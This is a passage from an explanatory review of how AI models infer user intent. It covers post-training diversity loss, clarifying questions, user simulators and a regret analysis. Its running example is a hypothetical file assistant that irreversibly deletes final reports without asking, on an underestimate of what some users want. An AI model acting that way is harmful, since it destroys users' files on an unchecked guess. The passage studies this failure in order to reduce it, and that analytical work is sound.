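Supervised fine-tuning caused more of the narrowing than any other stage, so the reward calculation explains only part of it. Like pretraining, fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, but the model learns the distribution of the example replies. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. If those models nearly always took "delete the old reports" to mean all of them, a model that imitated them perfectly would do the same, whatever users wanted.

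Reward training can cause a larger loss of diversity than it did in RL-Zero. RL-Zero's rewards mostly came from tasks such as mathematics and coding, where different solutions can earn the same score. In the Instruct version, reward training removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems. That training also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of instruction-following but only 38% on a set of programming problems. Suppressing the Think model's written reasoning did not restore the variety. Using a larger model may not help either. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models, and the larger tuned models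 mostly wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones.

These experiments measured differences between replies, which are only loosely related to differences between intents. For example, two plans for tidying a folder can read quite differently even though both delete the final versions of the files.

### Does the belief survive?

A narrow set of replies could come from a model that can still recognise intent B or from one that no longer can. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When they asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most correctly identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. When the models had to answer the same questions, they almost always answered directly. Even the models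 that most often asked for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so the 60 to 80% overstates how well they could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The models were fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 among the newest. But the experiment shows that an assistant can see more than one interpretation of a question even when it doesn't ask which one the user meant.

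Dierking and colleagues found that training can damage recognition too. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side in everyday decisions that involve cultural values, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which of two answers expressed that side, and much less often they could identify it but still gave the other answer.

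By the end of training, Llama-3.1 scored near zero both at recognising the opposing answer and at giving it on request. A brief round of training on recognition questions alone raised both scores above 90%, while the model's default choice stayed mostly the same. This quick recovery suggests that the model still had the knowledge but had trouble using it, although similar wording in the prompts for the two tasks may have helped.

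This training was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of real assistants combine many objectives. Still, if nearly every rewarded reply deletes everything, the file assistant may become worse at recognising intent B even when the user hints at it. To find out, developers would have to test whether the model recognises the user's intent separately from how it behaves.

Dierking and colleagues also propose letting developers specify how often each perspective should appear, and penalising departures from that target. This makes sense for contested questions with several acceptable answers. It would work poorly for the deletion request, because the model would keep the finals for a random 3% of users, as an estimator would. Asking users whether to keep the finals could satisfy both groups.

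### How ratings can favour guesses over questions

Raters usually see the conversation so far and compare possible next replies. A direct answer looks complete at that point, while a clarifying question has not yet helped the user. In 2024, two groups of researchers suggested that this teaches models to guess what users want instead of asking.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposed rating a reply by what happens next in the conversation. If the model asks a question, simulated users with different intents answer it, and the model then replies to each one. The question's score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score is the share it satisfies immediately, and the direct answer is preferred if the scores tie.

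To see the effect on the deletion request, suppose the starting model asks about the finals in 10% of cases and otherwise guesses in the usual proportions. Suppose also that a rater who sees only the question would give it a score of 0.5, and that every user would answer it correctly at no cost. With β at 0.25, reward training gives these shares:

| Reply | Before | Rated on its own | Rated by outcome | Rated by outcome, intents weighted equally |
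|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | 87.3% | 98.2% | 88.5% | 53.3% |
| Keep the finals | 2.7% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 1.6% |
| Ask | 10% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 45.1% |

When replies are rated on their own, the model almost never asks the question. Rating by outcome makes it only slightly more common, because asking satisfies just 3% more users than deleting everything. The last column is closer to Zhang and colleagues' simulation, which had one user for each distinct answer, regardless of how many real people might want that answer. Intent B then counts as much as intent A, and the model learns to ask far more often. Their training also used only the ranking of the replies, so a question that scored 1 would have the same advantage over an answer that scored 0.97 as over one that scored 0.5. Whether asking so often is worthwhile depends on how much it inconveniences the user, which this scoring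 mostly leaves out.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma to ask clarifying questions, then trained them further on preferences between questions. They scored how well the final answers matched the set of expected answers, from 0 to 100. Rating the questions by outcome raised this score by 5 to 7 points, while rating them with a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies changed it by −0.6 to +2.4 points.

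Outcome ratings were therefore better at identifying useful questions. But all these models asked a question every time, so the comparison does not test whether single-reply ratings cause models to guess, an explanation Zhang and colleagues present as speculation. They also trained a version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering. Its choices agreed with human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% from asking equally often at random. It did better at choosing to answer when the question was clear and its answer was right (61.9% compared with 55.4%).

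In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) blamed the same rating practice. They had GPT-4 classify 600 real requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It labeled more than 23% of them severely underspecified, meaning that they lacked important information and would be hard to answer well without it. GPT-4's most common response to these requests was still a direct answer.

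The 23% figure is uncertain. On artificial requests with known labels, the classifier caught only 13.9% of the severely underspecified ones and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. With those error rates, it could never flag more than 13.9% of any set of requests, so it must have behaved differently on the real requests to reach 23%. We therefore can't tell from this test whether 23% is too high or too low.

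Herlihy and colleagues then simulated users looking for films. When a request gave little detail about what the user wanted, asking up to three questions before answering led to better recommendations than answering immediately. Telling GPT-4 to ask about important missing details changed its behaviour, but telling it to consider whether it had enough information hardly did. The simulated users always answered if they could, whereas real ones might ignore a question or leave.

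Later work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that models still rarely ask clarifying questions in practice. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), most models handled the first turn of an ambiguous conversation reasonably well, but accuracy fell sharply on the second and third turns, and many models stopped asking questions too soon. Reasoning models were not consistently better.

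Models can also ask at the wrong times. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studied requests in which a model had to work out what the user was referring to. Without special training, the model asked no questions in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases but asked in 51.9% of the clear ones. Its accuracy was 78.2%, below the 79.2% it achieved by never asking. Training largely corrected this, and one trained version asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones.

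Newer methods also give more detailed rewards. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model separately for asking at the right moment and for asking a question that draws out the missing fact. The method trains the model with a simulated user that has access to the true intent, so the result depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

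### What changes after release

A model's belief about what users want can be right during training and become wrong as the users change. Herlihy and colleagues point out that raters may misjudge what end users want and that the user population shifts over time. They note that many OpenAssistant users had experience writing prompts, and suspect that novices leave more out of theirs.

Users also adapt to an assistant. In the running example, 20% of people want to keep the finals, and 6% of those people write the bare words "delete the old reports". The table shows how the true probability of intent B changes if either figure changes while people with intent A still write the bare words 48.5% of the time. The new figures are invented.

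| Situation | People who want to keep the finals | Of those, share who write the bare words | Probability of intent B after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| At training time | 20% | 6% | 3.0% |
| More customers from regulated firms | 60% | 6% | 15.7% |
| Users learn that it deletes everything | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Users come to expect a question | 20% | 30% | 13.4% |

If people learn that the assistant deletes everything, those who want to keep the finals will start to say so. This makes the assistant's low estimate for intent B more accurate, but only after some people have lost files. If people instead expect the assistant to ask, they can write shorter, more ambiguous requests. Developers who then train it to ask less often might find that many users rely on being asked.

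Training on recent conversations would help the model keep up with its users, but those conversations reflect how people wrote to the previous version. Herlihy and colleagues tested a method that learns from past conversations when to ask a clarifying question. They warn that it may fail if future users or requests differ from past ones.

A model may correctly infer what a new group of users wants and still not act on it after training. Suppose the assistant works at a firm where 60% of the people who send this request want to keep the finals, and the starting model infers this correctly from the context. If the reward model was trained on ratings from people who had ordinary users in mind, it might still give 0.03 to the reply that keeps the finals and 0.97 to the other. With β at 0.25, the tuned model would keep the finals in only 3.4% of its replies.

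## How far models' picture of users lies from real users

The probabilities in the deletion example are invented. To get real ones, a researcher would have to find out what people wanted when they sent a request and what probabilities a model gave to the same intents. A search of studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured both p and q for the same requests. Several studies measure part of the gap, and some report large differences.

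### What a direct measurement would need

The record of people's intents has to come from a source other than the request. An annotator who reads "delete the old reports" and writes down what the sender probably wanted is only guessing, as the model does. Asking the sender is better, ideally before any reply arrives, because replies change what people ask for. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), users stated an intention and then talked to a language model. In the control group, every prompt matched the stated intention in 38% of conversations, while more than half of the prompts departed from it in another 36%. The change mostly came right after the model's first answer.

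What the researcher can learn depends on how many people send each request. One person per request is enough to test calibration if there are many requests. If a model gives some intent a probability of 0.001 on each of 1,000 requests, about one of the 1,000 senders should have that intent, and finding 30 would reveal a serious error. But errors on different requests can cancel out in this test.

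With two people per request, the researcher can estimate the average size of the gap itself, as a squared distance:

Σ (p − q)² = Σ p² − 2 Σ pq + Σ q²

The sums run over intents. Σ p² is the chance that two people who send the same request have the same intent. Σ pq is the average probability that the model gives to the intents people have, and Σ q² depends only on the model. In the example, Σ p² − 2Σ pq + Σ q² = 0.9418 − 1.9381 + 0.9980 = 0.0017. Nearly all of this total comes from pairs in which both people have intent B, about one pair in 1,100. If every request were like this one, the researcher would need roughly 5,000 pairs for the estimate to be twice its standard error.

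Learning p for one request would take about a thousand interviews. That is feasible for a common request to a popular product, but most requests are too specific for that.

The model's probabilities are easier to obtain. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) describes a prompt that lists several interpretations of a question and instructs the model to assign each a probability, with the total adding up to 1. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) uses Bayes' rule instead. For each possible goal, the method instructs a language model to role-play a person with that goal, then measures the probability the model gives to the user's words. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles, so it raises the estimated probability that the user wants cocoa.

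The two methods could easily disagree, as stated and output probabilities do on opinion surveys.

### Checking guesses with the people concerned

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, came closest to testing a model's confidence against people's own judgments. Eighteen participants fed their last 200 emails into a system built on Llama 3.3 70B. The system wrote statements about each person, for example that they were annoyed by notifications from a certain website, and rated its confidence in each statement from 1 to 10. Each participant marked ten of the system's statements as right or wrong.

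The participants accepted 76% of the statements, including every one with the highest confidence rating. The system's Brier score, the average squared difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.17. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as well calibrated, but the ratings, used directly as probabilities, were hardly better than a fixed confidence of 76% for every statement, which would have scored about 0.18. Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence, so rescaling the ratings might make them more useful.

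Participants saw each statement before judging it, so their verdicts were not independent of the model, and people may accept a plausible description of themselves too readily. The statements were also mostly about lasting traits and habits, and a system could describe someone's habits correctly without knowing what they want done with a folder of reports.

In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (2024), Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo sort prompts into 24 types of intent, and participants confirmed or corrected the result. GPT-4 was better at recognising common intents, but GPT-3.5 often did better on less frequent ones. Both models are long out of date, but the result still matters for the deletion request because it shows that a model can get better at recognising common intents while getting worse at recognising rare ones.

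The 24 types are also much coarser than the intents an assistant has to tell apart. For example, deleting all the reports and deleting only the drafts would probably both count as "task automation". This may be why recognising the type helped so little. Even when a model identified the type correctly, users tended to prefer the answer to their original prompt over the answer to a version rewritten to suit the type.

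*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas and Craswell, 2023) also used people's own feedback as the standard for judging which documents are useful for a given web search. Thomas and Craswell collected careful feedback from real searchers and chose a model and prompt that agreed with it. The model's labels were as accurate as human labellers', but just paraphrasing the prompt changed the accuracy unpredictably.

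*ProAgentBench* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the prior, p(g). It sorts 7,222 real occasions when people used a language model into categories. Looking up information accounts for 35% and general knowledge questions for another 20%, while the two rarest named categories together contain three events. One could compare a model's prior with these frequencies. But the categories are again broad, and they are based on the content of each event, not on what users said they wanted.

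### When other readers supply the answer

Most tests of intent recognition use a reader's guess as the correct answer. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators read difficult prompts and wrote a sentence describing each user's goal. Intents written by Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.50 in similarity of meaning to the annotators' versions, where 1 means identical. The paper concludes that asking a model to state the intent does not reliably recover the user's goal. But the annotators also saw only the prompts, so the score measures how far a small model differs from human readers, and either could be wrong about the user.

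Readers also disagree about what a prompt implies. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), 51 people sorted 30 prompts into three classes by implied meaning. On average, two readers chose the same class 61% of the time. The most popular class was chosen by 72% of readers on the median prompt, but by only 43% on the most divisive one. A model's probabilities for each prompt could be scored against the distribution of readers' choices.

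However, this distribution describes how people read a prompt, which can differ from what its senders meant. If a thousand readers saw "delete the old reports", all of them might take it to mean every report, even though 3% of senders want to keep the final ones. A model that matched the readers perfectly would then assign zero probability to that intent.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares people's labels for the emotions in their own writing with labels from human annotators and language models. For both annotators and models, agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but their labels still did not closely match the writers' labels. Intents may be easier to read than emotions, since people usually write requests to be understood,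 but agreement between several models is still weak evidence that they have understood the user.

Models can sometimes guess more accurately than people. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), people and a language model had to work out the question behind a text. When choosing from three candidates, the people were right 60% of the time and the model 76%. If models can also outperform people at inferring the intent behind a request, scoring them against annotators will count some of the models' correct guesses as mistakes.

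### How simulated users differ from real ones

Researchers have measured one part of goal inference, the behaviour model p(x | g), on a much larger scale. A user simulator is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with an assistant. It usually receives a goal and writes what a person with that goal might write, so its messages are samples from a behaviour model that nobody had to specify by hand.

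Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, each with a summary of the user's goal written by a language model. Every simulator received the same goals and talked to the same assistant.

To compare behaviour instead of wording, a language model described the user in every conversation under six headings, which Mehri and colleagues call facets:

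- **Requests:** how explicit and complete they are, and how the user divides the goal between messages.
- **Responses:** how the user reacts to answers, including feedback and new constraints.
- **Context:** what background the user gives, and whether they volunteer it or wait to be asked.
- **Communication style:** tone, length, formatting and politeness.
- **DAMSL dialogue acts:** what each message contributes and how it relates to earlier ones.
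- **SGD dialogue acts:** a simpler set of labels for each message, such as "inform", "request" and "affirm".

Another model converted each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. A clustering algorithm used these lists to sort the real and simulated conversations into 500 groups. The share of real conversations in each group gives one distribution, P, and the share of simulated conversations gives another, Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

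JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. It rises when a simulator leaves out things real users do, and also when the simulator does things real users rarely do. As a baseline, Mehri and colleagues also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
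| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

In coding, even the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users as real users were from one another, and in writing they were more than twenty times as far. UserLM-8b came closest to real users in writing, but it was trained on WildChat, so its training data may have included some of the test conversations. Larger models were consistently better in only two of the model families.

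When Gemini 3.1 Pro played a coding user, it was good at asking for alternatives and rejecting proposed solutions. But it rarely reproduced real users' terse, businesslike messages and blunt orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Across the simulators, requests and context matched real behaviour more closely than communication style and dialogue acts did. This is mildly reassuring for goal inference, which probably depends more on the content of requests than on their politeness.

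The ranking of simulators is more trustworthy than any single divergence value. Changing the clustering algorithm or the number of groups left the ranking almost unchanged, but the values depend on how the researchers describe behaviour. When Mehri and colleagues used the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, all the divergences were low, which they argue reflects shared topics and vocabulary. A test with 15 annotators supports their groups. Shown two descriptions from one group and one from another, people picked the odd one out 87% of the time.

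The simulators were told the goals, so the study measures how closely they reproduce behaviour given those goals. It cannot show whether a model accurately estimates how common each goal is. A language model inferred the goals from each conversation, so they leave out anything a user wanted but never mentioned. The comparison also pools people with different goals, so a simulator that swapped the behaviour of two equally common groups would still match the total, much as models M and N both predicted "clean this up" perfectly. For the true distributions, the divergence between simulated and real users who share a goal, averaged across goals, is at least as large as the pooled divergence.

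A low divergence would not rule out the error in the deletion example either. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q in that example is only about 0.01, which is smaller than the baseline difference between two groups of real users.

### Why agents do better with simulated users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how such differences affect an agent's results. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, in which an agent looks up and changes database records. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 of the tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

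The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real people and with up to 77.8% of simulated ones. A developer who relied on the most favourable simulator would expect the agent to fail on 22% of tasks, when it fails on 36% with real people.

Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by how easy the simulated customers were to serve. They tended to give all the details at the start, such as a full name, email address and order number, where a real customer might say only that they need help with a return. They also stayed patient when the agent made mistakes. Real customers complained, while simulators more often tried another approach. The contrast was large for GPT-4o, an older model:

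| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

This explanation is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not vary one behaviour at a time to test it. Giving more detail doesn't always help the agent succeed. UserLM-8b included nearly twice as many identifiers per message as real people did, yet the agent did worse with it than with real people. The same was true of the other three simulators trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions.

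A simulator's realism also depends on the setting. HumanLM-opinion was almost level with the best simulators on WildChat coding conversations, but had the lowest overall realism score among those listed for the customer-service tasks. Telling a simulator how real people behave may not be enough to make it realistic. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for people.

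The success rates are an imperfect guide to whether customers got what they wanted. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, but people judged 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Models can also misjudge how satisfied users are, as well as how they write. GPT-5.1, asked to rate the same conversations, rated task completion slightly lower than people did but the experience much higher, and overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

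Zhou and colleagues assigned each participant a customer to play, so they knew every goal exactly, unlike Mehri and colleagues. But participants may write differently when the order is not really theirs. The benchmark's designers also chose how often each goal occurs, so this study can't be used to estimate p(g) either.

Simulators' tendency to give too much detail could still distort goal inference. If an assistant inferred intents by the role-playing method in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, a simulated person told to keep the finals would probably mention them more reliably than real people do. The assistant would then underestimate how often people with intent B write only the bare words, which could lead it to the example model's belief. None of these studies tested whether this happens, so it remains a prediction.

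### Learning from what real users write

Training a simulator on real conversations can help, at least for open-ended tasks. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant against different simulators, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was Qwen2.5-14B instructed to play a user, and another was the same model further trained on WildChat users' messages.

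The assistant that had practised with the role-playing model learned to score well with that simulated user, but the improvement did not carry over to people. In a study with 283 people, it won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. The assistant that had practised with the trained simulator won 58%.

Suh and colleagues then ran automated tests on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Giving the role-playing model a personality, such as impatience, improved the resulting assistant but did not close the gap. Using a larger role-playing model did not close it either, whereas a larger simulator trained on real messages did produce a better assistant. The trained simulator's advantage over role-playing was greatest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding, where the correct answer usually doesn't depend on the user. WildBench also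 comes from WildChat, and this overlap favours the trained simulator, so the study with people is the stronger evidence.

General-purpose assistants may simulate users poorly partly because of their assistant training. In a preliminary experiment on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3.5-4B was closer to real users than the assistant version. This fits the loss of variety that other researchers have measured after assistant training, but the result comes from a single small model.

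### Recovering hidden goals

All these simulators were given the goal. An assistant has to infer it, and Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this with planning problems in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*. In their example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, assuming it will schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, leaving the user overdrawn.

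Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems in five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each complete goal had two to six conditions, for example that one block be on top of another. They removed one to five conditions from the robot's copy of the goal. They also gave the human two to four false beliefs about the starting situation, and worked out the plan this human would expect the robot to follow. They then gave the language model the robot's incomplete goal, both versions of the starting situation and the plan the human expected, and it had to name every condition the human wanted and no others.

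None of the models asked a question before answering, but the prompts directly requested the goals, which weakens this as evidence that the models are reluctant to ask. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first and had a version of DeepSeek-R1, another language model, answer as the human. The table shows how often two of the models named exactly the right conditions, with the same wording for the final prompt.

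| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Before asking questions, Qwen found 75% of the hidden conditions in the Rovers domain, while Gemma found 30% in Satellite. A third model, Mistral, got 3% of the Blocksworld problems completely right. Asking helped Gemma greatly in Blocksworld but made Qwen worse in four of the five domains. One likely reason is that the models added more conditions nobody wanted after asking. The share of answers with at least one such addition rose from 11% to 36% for Qwen and from 17% to 33% for Gemma. Many runs ended early because of time or memory limits, so the before and after figures do not always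 cover the same problems.

The simulated human affected these results in both directions. Sometimes it listed all the goals, which left the model nothing to infer. At other times it gave false information, such as saying that the robot's incomplete list was exhaustive. A real person with the same false beliefs might not realise there was anything to explain.

The experiment used mid-sized open models, and stronger systems may do better. It tested whether a model's best answer matched one known goal, but did not record the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. The computer also chose the goals at random, so knowing what people usually want would not have helped, although an assistant that receives four ambiguous words has to rely on that knowledge.

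## What the gap costs a system that acts on its belief

In the deletion example, suppose that deleting everything without asking is worth 1 to a user with intent A and −100 to a user with intent B, who permanently loses the final reports. Asking first is worth 0.8 to either user, because answering takes a little time. These payoffs, like the earlier probabilities, are invented.

| Action | Payoff under A | Payoff under B | Expected value under q | Expected value under p |
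|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything at once | 1 | −100 | 0.899 | −2.03 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An assistant that takes the action with the highest expected value under its own belief will delete the reports. Its regret is the expected value of the best available action minus that of deleting, both calculated from the users' true intents. Here that is 0.8 − (−2.03) = 2.83 per request. The regret comes from the three users in every 100 who lose their final reports. The other 97 are slightly better off than if the assistant had asked.

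If b is the probability of intent B, deleting has an expected value of 1 − 101b, which exceeds 0.8 only when b is below about 0.002. The model's estimate of 0.001 is just below that threshold and the true probability of 0.03 is well above it, so an error of about three percentage points changes the decision.

### How much harm a small gap allows

Write V_p(a) for the expected value of action a under the true distribution and V_q(a) for its expected value under the model's belief. Let a\* be the best action under p and â the one the system chooses. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

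regret = V_p(a\*) − V_p(â) = [V_p(a\*) − V_q(a\*)] + [V_q(a\*) − V_q(â)] + [V_q(â) − V_p(â)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because the system chose â for having the highest value under q. Each of the other two is an error in the value of a single action. Replacing q with p moves some probability from certain intents to others, and the total amount moved is the total variation distance, TV. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, moving that much probability can't change an action's expected value by more than R × TV. Therefore

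regret ≤ 2R × TV

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that TV is at most √(KL/2). Substituting this gives a bound in terms of the quantity that cross-entropy training reduces:

regret ≤ R √(2 KL)

In the example, R is 101 and the actual regret is 2.83, while the two bounds are 5.9 and 38.7. The first bound is about twice the actual regret because it allows for errors in the value of both actions, even though asking is worth 0.8 whatever the user wants. The second is much looser because Pinsker's inequality is weak when the error concerns a rare event.

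The second bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only if the KL divergence on this request is below about 0.0000005 nats. Even if people always stated their intents, guaranteeing this for a request as rare as the example would require an average training loss within 0.00000000000005 nats per token of the optimum.

Some decisions need a condition this strong. Suppose two intents are almost equally likely, and each calls for a different action, worth 101 if right and 0 if wrong. If a model leans very slightly towards the wrong intent, its regret almost equals the second bound.

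On the deletion request, the assistant can lose more than 0.1 by deleting only if it puts the probability of intent B below 0.2% when the true figure is above 0.3%, an error that requires a KL divergence of at least 0.0002 nats. It can also lose more than 0.1 by asking when it should delete, but only at a larger divergence. Any model within 0.0002 nats of the truth on this request therefore loses no more than 0.1. This limit is about 400 times looser than the general one.

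A small gap limits the harm when the stakes are bounded, but the required accuracy rises with the square of the stakes. If losing the finals counted as −1,000 instead of −100, the general bound would require a KL divergence about a hundred times smaller, although about ten times smaller would be enough for the deletion request alone. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, the bound gives no protection at any divergence above zero.

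### When the gap does no harm

A wrong belief adds no regret if it leads to the same action as the right one. A model that thought intents A and B equally likely would have a KL divergence of 0.56 nats on the deletion request, more than seven times the example model's. But its regret would be zero, because it would ask the user, which is the best action.

The effect of the gap also depends on the size of the loss. If the folder has a backup, a user with intent B might lose only 1 instead of 100 when the finals are deleted. Deleting everything is then worth 0.94 under p and 0.998 under q, so the example model correctly deletes everything. The model chooses wrongly only when the loss under intent B is between about 5.7 and 199. Deleting is right for smaller losses despite the risk, while for larger ones even a probability of 0.001 is enough to make the model ask. Regret is highest just below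 199, where it approaches 5.8.

For many requests, one action suits every likely intent. If the user had written "show me the old reports", a full list would serve both users who plan to delete everything and users who want to keep the finals. An error in q about these two intents would not matter, even if it made the KL divergence infinite. An assistant can therefore satisfy most of its users even when its belief about what they want is inaccurate, and a test made up of such requests would not reveal the inaccuracy.

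### Three ways to act on a belief

The calculations above assume that the assistant maximises expected value. It could instead serve the intent it considers most likely, or pick an intent at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns, and serve that one. If the user has intent B, asking is the better of the two available actions. The table gives the true expected value of each rule, first for an assistant whose belief is correct and then for the example model.

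| Rule | Belief equal to p | Belief equal to q |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the likeliest intent | −2.03 | −2.03 |
| Sample an intent and serve it | −1.95 | −2.03 |
| Maximise expected value | 0.80 | −2.03 |

Correcting the belief gains 2.83 for the assistant that maximises expected value and almost nothing for the others. A developer could spend heavily on closing the gap and see no benefit if the assistant then acts on the most plausible interpretation. A language model that always gives its most probable reply is close to the first rule, and one that samples its replies is closer to the second.

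The first two rules have an advantage, because an assistant can follow them without knowing how much is at stake. An assistant that maximises expected value needs payoffs as well as probabilities. Suppose it has the right probabilities but puts the loss under intent B at 5 instead of 100. It will value deletion at 0.82, delete the reports and incur the same regret of 2.83. If it infers payoffs from what people do, it can make this kind of error because its model of human behaviour is wrong.

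### Searching through many plans

An agent planning how to tidy a folder may compare hundreds of plans. Its estimates of their value will contain errors, and it has probably overestimated the plan it rates highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average before anyone compares them.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than estimated. Their original paper understated how long the effect persists when the options' true values differ. The table uses the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*.

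| Difference between the options' true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An overestimated plan does harm when the system chooses it over a better option whose value is well known, such as asking the user. When all three options are worth zero, the result falls short of the estimate, but the choice does no harm because nothing better was available.

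Suppose that every plan the file assistant considers is really worth 0.5, that its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that it knows asking is worth 0.8. If it considers one plan, there is a 7% chance that its estimate exceeds 0.8 and it goes ahead without asking. With ten plans, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds 0.8 is 50%, and with thirty it is 87%. The assistant makes more mistakes because it considers more plans, even though neither the plans nor the individual estimates are any worse.

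Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with prior knowledge about such options. If the true values of plans have a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation e, the corrected estimate is

μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − μ)

With a mean of 0.5, an s of 0.1 and an e of 0.2, an estimate of 0.91 shrinks to 0.58, so the assistant asks instead of acting. Shrinking the estimates requires knowing how much plans really vary and how large the errors are. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change the ranking of the plans, so it helps the assistant decide whether to act or ask, but not which plan to choose.

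Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, scored them on a set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They then checked the results on 600 other questions. When the model selected on 16 questions, its final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the other 600. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

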